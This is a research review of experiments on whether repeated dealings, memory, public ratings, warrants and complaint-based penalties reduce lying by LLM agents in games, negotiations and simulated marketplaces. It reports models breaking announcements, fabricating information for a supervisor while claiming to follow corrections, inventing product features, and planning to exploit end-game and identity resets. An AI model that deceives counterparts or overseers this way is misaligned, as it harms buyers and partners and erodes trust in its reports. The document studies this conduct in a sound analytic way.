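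In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke more announcements over time. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit the agents who volunteered, but it seems more likely that several agents backed out at the same moment, each counting on another to volunteer. Only 4% of the breaks were in the plan, and the average payoff was negative in nine of the ten rounds, whereas a successful free-rider earns 1.

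### The partner's model matters

Shi and colleagues also placed a single agent running on one model among four agents running on another. The next table shows how often the single agent broke its announcements, averaged over the six games and over two positions, announcing first and announcing last.

| Model | Among its own kind | Among four GPT-5.2 | Among four Claude Opus 4.6 | Among four Llama 4 Maverick |
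|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | – | 33% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 46% | – | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 61% | 50% | – |

All three models broke the fewest announcements when playing among Claude agents. This is consistent with honest partners encouraging honesty, but Claude agents also differ from other agents in how they play, and an agent can break an announcement because it changed its mind after hearing the others. In the weakest-link game, the single Claude agent among GPT agents broke 60% of its announcements when it announced first, but 13% when it announced last, after hearing the others.

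Repeated play did not protect a lone Llama agent in the diner's dilemma. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama treating announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding.

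Their own figures do not fit this explanation well. When Llama announced first, the GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements and the Claude agents broke 14%, yet Llama lost more to the Claude agents. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time among Claude agents and about 31% of the time among GPT agents, and that the others almost always ordered the expensive one. So the Claude agents mostly didn't deceive Llama, which kept ordering the cheap dish even though they had said they would not. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the gap reversed and the Llama agents earned 2.85 more each, which is also hard to reconcile with the explanation.

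The case is still relevant to bargaining, because expecting to deal again deters a party from taking advantage only if the other side responds. If a user's agent keeps making concessions to the same counterpart, that counterpart has no reason to stop taking advantage of it.

The paper describes Claude and GPT as fully truthful by the fourth round of the diner's dilemma when they played in mixed groups, but this can only apply to some of those groups, probably those with a Claude majority. Four GPT agents playing with one Claude agent that announced first broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds. The average could not have been that high if they had broken none from the fourth round on.

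### Why the one-shot rate is not a baseline

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis by the lead researcher, compares the repeated games to the group's one-shot experiment with assigned promises. Models broke 56.6% of their announcements in the one-shot games and an average of 49% in the repeated ones. The two experiments also differ in almost every other respect, so the difference of about eight points may not be due to repetition.

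| | One-shot games | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick |
| Source of the announcement | The researchers | The model |
| Other players | A list of announcements in the prompt | Four live agents |
| Order of announcements | All at once | In turn |
| Private plan | None | Before every announcement |
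| Group size | Three to five | Five |
| Situations | Every possible combination of announcements | Whatever combinations the agents produced |
| Recorded action | The most common of five answers | Each agent's own answer |

No model appears in both experiments. Shi assigned the one-shot announcements rather than letting the models write them, because choosing what to promise and deciding whether to keep the promise are separate abilities, and a model that writes its own announcement can avoid promises it would want to break.

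In the first round of the repeated games, the agents had no shared history, as in a one-shot game, yet they broke 70% of their announcements, compared with 56.6% in the one-shot games. This gap must come from the differences in models and protocol, and it is larger than the difference one might attribute to repetition.

Comparing early and late rounds within the same experiment is more informative, but it also lacks a control. Agents might have become more honest over ten rounds simply through practice. A control group that played ten rounds with a new partner each time would separate the effect of meeting the same party again from the effect of practice.

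The thesis also contrasts lies in the one-shot games, most of which the models did not acknowledge, with planned lies in the repeated games. The protocol may again explain much of the difference, since models were asked for a plan only in the repeated games.

Its third experiment suggests that lie rates can also miss deception by silence. Agents gathered resources over many rounds and could send free-form messages, but didn't have to announce anything. Those with shared goals mostly deceived by making things up on the spot, while those with competing goals mostly planned to withhold information and then sent no message. If a negotiating model responded to a continuing relationship by withholding information, its lie rate would fall even though its counterpart learned less.

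### A supervisor who loses trust

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a continuing relationship between a worker and a supervisor. The worker model completes 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup, with up to three attempts at each. A GPT-5-mini supervisor comments on every attempt and updates a trust score that starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. Afterwards, a GPT-5 auditor reads the whole record and labels each attempt as deceptive or not.

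Across 20 runs per model, the share of deceptive attempts ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Attempts labelled deceptive | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79% | −0.90 |

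These rates depend heavily on the auditor's rules and the scenario. The auditor counts a statistic as falsified if the worker takes it from outside the company files without labelling it as external, so some of the attempts it flags may be sourcing failures rather than efforts to mislead. The rates also rose when Xu and colleagues changed the scenario from consulting to planning a student hackathon, from 31% to 56% for o4-mini and from 64% to 89% for GPT-4o. When they compared the auditor with a human expert on one run, the two agreed on 15 of the 16 attempts.

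Unexpected events put pressure on the worker in about half of the tasks. In a mild version, the sales team might prefer stronger claims about returns, and in the most severe version, the company could lose a $2 million project. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% under low pressure to 48% under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46% to 65% under high pressure, then fell to 51% under critical pressure, where it tended to remind itself to be honest. GPT-4o's error margins are large enough that this pattern could be noise. More severe events also brought more urgency, more scrutiny and more dramatic wording, so it is unclear how much of DeepSeek V3.1's increase, if any, was due to the money at stake.

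Models that deceived more also earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.8 across the 11 averages. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a worker that had lost trust became more honest afterwards.

The set-up gave the worker little reason to lie less. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal the trust score, so the worker could only infer distrust from the comments. The supervisor could reject an attempt but could not dismiss the worker or cancel the remaining tasks. F in the condition was therefore close to zero despite the long relationship.

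Some of the case studies suggest that a long relationship can produce further lies. Xu and colleagues describe chains in which a worker drifts from its instructions, the supervisor doesn't explicitly correct it, and it ends up fabricating information. Workers also often ignored corrections. For example, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round a cited document came from, but the model kept getting this wrong while claiming to have understood the requirement. A negotiator who has falsely claimed a cost of 80 faces a related problem in the next deal, because admitting that the true cost is 60 would expose the earlier lie.

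Across models, longer runs also had higher deception rates (a correlation of 0.72). Runs were longer when the worker failed tasks and had to try again, so the correlation does not show that time makes models more deceptive. Xu and colleagues attribute it to weaker ability.

### Announcing the next meeting

None of these experiments told a negotiating model whether it would meet its counterpart again. The closest studies put models in repeated games, but they measure cooperation rather than lying. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023) found that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience. F would be large for anyone who expected to meet such an unforgiving counterpart again. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation based on repetition deteriorated when an agent's partners varied. Neither result shows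 whether a model is more truthful about its costs when it expects to meet its counterpart again.

### When people learn that the other side lied

*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (2000), by Terry Boles, Rachel Croson and Keith Murnighan, reports the closest experiment with people. Anonymous pairs played four ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The players exchanged messages, and each lacked some information about the other's resources or alternatives. In some conditions the researchers later revealed this information, which exposed earlier lies with games still to play.

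Proposers and responders chose deceptive strategies about equally often, but proposers told more outright lies. Both were more deceptive when their private information was never revealed, as the comparison between hidden and exposed costs predicts. Responders also punished exposed liars by rejecting their offers more often than similar offers from truthful proposers or from proposers whose lies had stayed hidden.

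Exposure nevertheless had little effect on what the liars did next. The GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma also changed little after being exposed, but Claude mostly stopped making false announcements once the other agents had seen them fail. For people, the prospect of exposure may have deterred lying more than exposure itself. The models' response to that prospect has not yet been tested, because nobody told them before their first announcement that they would face the same partners again.

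## Does a record of past conduct keep models honest?

A seller who never meets the same buyer twice can still lose business by lying if other buyers hear about it. A bad review can make many of them slightly less willing to deal with the seller, while an angry buyer who tells no one withdraws only its own business.

Take the seller who earns 20 from an honest deal and another 10 if the buyer believes a false cost. Suppose 50 more buyers will look at the seller's reviews, and a bad one makes each of them 2 percentage points less likely to buy. The seller then loses one sale on average (50 × 0.02), so F, the loss in later dealings, is 20. If buyers later find out and leave a bad review more than half the time, the seller loses more than it gains by lying on average, even if every buyer believes the lie during the deal.

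### What the model has to know

A person who loses customers after lying remembers both the lie and the loss, but a language model normally starts each deal with only the information its developer puts in the prompt. A record of past conduct can therefore affect the model's next statement only if the prompt includes the relevant details.

| Arrangement | Cost of a discovered lie | What the model has to know or work out |
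|---|---|---|
| Partners remember past acts | The misled partner trusts the liar less or leaves | This partner has its record and will act on it |
| Strangers can see a score | New partners are wary from the start | Others can see the score, and lies lower it |
| A penalty reduces later sales | The platform lowers the liar's rating, and fewer buyers choose it | Its own false claim caused the drop in sales |

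A developer can state these facts in advance or leave the model to learn them from its results. Learning from results is harder because a seller's sales can also fall for other reasons, such as a rival cutting its price. Models may also miss a partner's suspicion, since those acting as customer-service agents lied about as often to wary customers as to trusting ones.

### Neighbours who remember

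*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* tested the effect of memory on 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared natural resource. Each turn, an agent could announce whether it would attack on the next turn and, if so, whom. In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how well its neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions.

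Memory of their neighbours' conduct left the models' share of false announcements largely unchanged, while a prompt that permitted lying raised it from 44% to 65%.

In most false announcements, an agent either made a threat it never carried out or named one neighbour and attacked another. Switching targets doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements when agents had permission to lie, which accounts for most of the increase in false announcements. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked (0.4% to 2% of all announcements), though the share of peace promises they broke must have been higher. Memory made these broken promises rarer, so it may have deterred the most harmful kind of lie but not the common kinds.

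Memory may have had so little effect because an agent that sees its neighbours' records still has to infer that they can see its own. Some apparent lies may also have been changes of plan. An agent that announces an attack and then finds that its target has built a larger army has good reason to call it off, even if doing so harms its record.

In the main set of runs with announcements, memory cut the share ending in extinction from 13% to zero, although the number of attacks hardly changed. The records seem to have helped the agents that read them more than they improved anyone's conduct.

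### Customers who recognise an expert

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, varied the agents' memory in a market closer to bargaining. Four GPT-5.1 agents acted as experts, such as mechanics or doctors, and four others acted as their customers. Each customer had a small or a big problem, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and fixed both kinds.

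Where no rules prevented it, an expert could give the cheap treatment for a big problem, give the thorough one when the cheap one would be enough, or charge for the thorough one after giving the cheap one. The last of these is most like misstating a cost. Customers played 16 rounds, and in half of the conditions they could recognise each expert from earlier rounds.

Recognition had small effects. It often reduced under-treatment and false charging but increased unnecessary treatment, and it had no consistent effect on welfare. Instructing the experts to care about equal or efficient outcomes reduced fraud far more.

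One reason is that customers can remember only what they find out. If a customer's problem remains unsolved, the customer knows that the expert under-treated it, but if it is solved, the customer can't tell whether the cheap treatment would have been enough. The customers also paid more attention to prices than to the incentives those prices gave experts, so a dishonest expert could keep its business by charging low prices.

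Theory predicts that reputation will have no effect here on purely self-interested experts, because everyone knew that the sixteenth round was the last. People respond to reputation in such markets anyway. Erlei and Meub found that the benefits of reputation were less stable among the models than in earlier human experiments, and often reversed.

### Recognising a saboteur

A record can deter only if the people or models who read it draw the right conclusions. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiations. The same five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row, each with five issues, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary hard bargaining.

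After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. The transcripts did not carry over, so these scores were all an agent knew about earlier games. In one method, the agent counted good and bad conduct, and a formula turned the counts into a score:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{good} + 1}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + 2}$$

In a simplified example, an agent with no record starts with a score of 0.5, and three good observations and one bad one raise it to 0.67. The actual version also scaled the counts for each game and gave older games less weight. In another method, the agent chose its own criteria.

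The researchers focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game, in groups with two hard bargainers, agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. Random guessing among four counterparts would have identified the saboteur 25% of the time.

This knowledge did not reliably lead to deals. The table shows how often groups with only one hard bargainer reached agreement when agents chose their own criteria for trust.

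| What the agents had | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Trust scores and guidance on using them | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and the same guidance | 33.5% | 55.5% |

Scores without guidance made no statistically significant difference for either model, although Gemini gained 12 points. With guidance, Grok gained 23 points and Gemini gained 16. Random scores did not produce these gains, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on using them. In groups with two hard bargainers, Grok gained at most 12 points and Gemini showed no significant change.

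Many of the failures were near misses. Since the saboteur almost always voted no, a deal needed the vote of every honest party. Often, one hard bargainer held out for better terms on a deal that already met its minimum, and its vote and the saboteur's blocked the deal. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it realised that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8% of these cases. Some agents reasoned that the saboteur's opposition meant the deal would fail whatever they did.

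The experiment doesn't test whether reputation deters deception. The saboteur had fixed instructions to prevent agreement, so it had no reason to protect its trust score, and Sarker and colleagues did not count false statements. Their findings suggest that deterrence would be weak among such agents, because an agent that recognises an untrustworthy party may still not act on that knowledge.

### Ratings that strangers can see

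Online marketplaces show buyers the ratings of sellers they have never dealt with. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality products and how to advertise them, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. Buyers then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and everyone could see each seller's totals.

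The platform fixed prices so that a seller earned $4 on a high-quality product sold honestly, $1 on a low-quality product sold honestly and $6 on a low-quality product sold as high-quality. A seller who lied earned $2 more than from the best honest choice. Since a later honest sale was worth $4, bad ratings would make lying unprofitable only if each false sale lost the seller, on average, more than half a later sale.

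In another version of the market, sellers could also back a high-quality claim with a warrant, a deposit of $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. A liar who was challenged lost $2 instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge with probability s, a liar's average profit is 6 − 8s dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when s is above one quarter.

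| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Share of sales that were deceptive | 13% | 3% |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Warrants reduced deception, but they are not a form of reputation. A seller that lies loses its deposit on the current sale, so a warrant works even if that seller never trades again. The experiment had no market without ratings, so it can't show whether ratings made sellers more honest.

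Deception under ratings alone also varied widely. In a later test, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and planted news of rising fees, a price war or a debt crisis. They expected this pressure to encourage deception, but deceptive sales averaged only 7 to 10 per run, compared with 45.8 in the original market. Letting sellers talk may have had a larger effect than the financial pressure, but the design does not separate the two.

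When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them said they would exploit the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter. About 63% planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Asking about these tactics may have given sellers the idea. The number of low-quality products peaked in the first round, then stayed between about 10 and 13 per round, with no obvious surge at the end.

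The reputation score in *PieArena* also can't show whether a record of past conduct deters lying. An LLM judge assigns the score after the negotiation ends, so the negotiators can't respond to it, and no later partner would see it. If honest negotiators receive better scores, that shows only how the judge rates honesty.

### Asking sellers to be honest

Besides showing buyers a rating, Yang and colleagues designed a penalty meant to make lying unprofitable. They built their marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. In each simulation, 30 sellers run by language models revised their product listings over five or six rounds. The sellers could see their rivals' listings and their own ratings and sales. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025.

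Before testing the penalty, the researchers tried asking for honesty in six ways: a polite request, a strict rule, an ethical appeal, a checklist, a plain instruction to list only genuine features, and a warning about consequences. Each instruction referred the model to its product's true attributes, so the model could follow it without guessing.

Only the warning substantially reduced false claims, and only in two models. It said that false attributes mislead buyers, whose complaints lower the seller's reputation and lead to a penalty. Without any honesty instruction, between 82% and 99% of the attributes each model added were false. With the warning, the rate was 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, but still 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

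The honesty instructions conflicted with another part of the prompt, which told the seller that its "ONLY objective is to beat competitors on attractiveness". A second version of the test told the model to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which it could reasonably have taken to include a polite request for honesty. So the experiment shows that models often follow a sales instruction over a conflicting honesty instruction, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave when they aren't told to put winning first.

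### Setting a penalty without knowing the truth

A platform usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues designed their penalty to account for misled buyers who never complain and buyers who complain about honest sellers.

1. In each round, the platform calculates the share of a seller's buyers who complained.
2. It estimates how many complaints an honest seller would receive by looking at the sellers with the fewest. In the simulation this is about 5%.
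3. It adds a margin of half, which gives an allowance of 7.5%. A seller below that level incurs no penalty.
4. It multiplies any excess by a factor that increases with the seller's current rating, and subtracts the result from the rating.
5. A lower rating means fewer sales in later rounds, but the rating gradually recovers if complaints stop.

With r for the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, D for the share of buyers who complain and c here for the overall severity of the penalty, the amount subtracted is

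$$c\,(1 + 3.6\,r)\,\max(0,\; D - 0.075)$$

Suppose 17.5% of a seller's buyers complain, which is 10 points above the allowance. A seller with the top rating loses 0.46c, while one with the lowest possible rating loses 0.10c. The simulation assumes that buyers trust highly rated sellers and are less likely to notice their false claims, so the same number of misled buyers produces 4.6 times as many complaints at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The larger penalty for highly rated sellers compensates for this difference.

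The platform never sees which buyers were misled, so it can't learn the 4.6 from complaints, and the designers have to assume it. The estimate in step 2 also works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which would not be true of a market full of the models in this study. The researchers suggest looking at an even lower part of the range when liars are common, but if every seller lied, the sellers with the fewest complaints would be liars too.

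### The penalty changed little without a note

Sellers in the main experiment knew that their sales depended on their rating, but not that false claims would lower it. Yang and colleagues compared sellers whose ratings could fall with sellers whose ratings stayed high whatever they did, and also varied a short note in the prompt.

When the seller received a generic note to review its approach, the penalty had almost no effect on false claims. The seller could see its rating and sales every round but changed its listings little in response. The generic note alone also had little effect.

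The large drop in false claims came when a seller whose rating had fallen received a different note, which attributed the fall to a recent change in its listing and ended with "Reverse that specific change this round." Sellers went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered unless later prompts repeated the lesson. With those reminders, the rate of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini. Of the open models, Llama settled at about 20% and Gemma at 16%.

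Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after a real loss. But the note tells the seller what went wrong and what to do about it. To rule out obedience, they would need to give the same note to sellers whose ratings had not fallen. If those sellers also removed their latest claims, the loss would matter less than the instruction.

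The sellers' stated reasons have the same problem. Under the penalty and the note, 62% to 80% of their explanations attributed a fall in rating or sales to a claim they had added, which roughly repeated the note they had just been given. With an alternative prompt, sellers were told in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales. They gave similar reasoning in 27% to 69% of cases, but about half of the added claims were still false.

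These models became much more honest when someone connected a specific loss to a specific change, but a penalty and a general explanation of it weren't enough. A developer could build such a reminder into a sales agent, but a marketplace can't count on every seller to install one.

### Protecting buyers from sellers who still lie

A rating can protect buyers without making a seller more honest, because fewer people buy from a seller with a low rating. This protection matters in this marketplace because buyers had no way to spot a false feature. As buyers choosing between an honest listing and one with invented features, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini chose the false listing at least 95% of the time. Gemma chose false listings least often, but still chose a listing with one invented feature 80% of the time.

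The study's welfare measure adds the share of buyers who were misled to the share of sales an honest seller lost because of mistaken complaints, then makes the total negative, so the best possible score is zero. The complaint-based penalty came closest to zero for all four models. Under this penalty, honest sellers kept all of their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 89% under the same design without the allowance. They kept 96% under three standard reputation systems.

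The sellers in all of these comparisons received the corrective note, so the results show which penalty works best alongside it, but not how much a penalty would help if sellers ignored the note.

Yang and colleagues also instructed sellers to exploit the allowance by keeping complaints just below it. But between 47% and 77% of the claims the models added were false, far more than the allowance could hide, and their ratings collapsed. A seller that calculated correctly could have misled about 2% of buyers without penalty.

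This kind of penalty would be harder to use in price bargaining. A buyer can complain when a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but may never find out that the seller lied about its costs. Without a complaint, the seller's rating doesn't change.

### Reputation among people

Three well-known studies of reputation and trust among people measure the consequences of a bad record or a lie, but not whether having a record makes people lie less.

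Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, paired novices with more experienced negotiators over email. The researchers told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive bargaining. The reputation was fictitious, but those novices viewed their counterparts' intentions more negatively, competed harder and tried less often to find joint gains, and their pairs created less value. Experienced negotiators usually claimed more for themselves, but those with the tough reputation lost this advantage.

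The experiment shows that a reputation can change how others negotiate even when it is false. If models react the same way, a mistaken warning about an honest agent could make both sides lose some of the surplus. However, the reputation in the experiment was for toughness, which is different from dishonesty, and the experiment did not count lies.

In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues measured what a good record is worth to a seller. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names with little history. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name. This gives sellers a reason to protect their ratings, but the dealer described his postcards honestly under every name, so the study could not show whether sellers lie less to protect their ratings.

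Other evidence from eBay suggests that sellers behave worse when their ratings are about to lose their value. Lei and colleagues cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. Buyers also complain about late parcels and poor packaging, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that departing sellers lied more.

Experiments on trust can separate the harm done by a lie from the harm done by bad conduct. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) gave participants $6 in each round of a game. A participant could keep the money or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. Unknown to the participants, the partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also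 received messages promising a substantial return.

Participants who had lost money without receiving a false promise eventually trusted their partner again after a run of fair returns. Participants whose partner had also lied to them never fully regained that trust, even after an apology and a new promise. A promise to behave better sped up the recovery of trust, but less effectively after a lie.

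A partner that keeps all $18 instead of returning $9 gains $9. If the participant then refuses to pass the money in one later round, the partner loses the $9 it would have kept in a fair exchange, which cancels the gain. A second refusal leaves the partner worse off than if it had returned the $9. But Schweitzer and colleagues wrote the lies themselves, so they measured what a lie costs in later dealings, not whether that cost deters people from lying.

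In an experiment by Aaron Nichols and colleagues, people who could back their claims with a voluntary warrant shared more true information and less false information. Lei and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their own design. It is evidence that a visible cost makes people more truthful, but it tested deposits rather than reputations.
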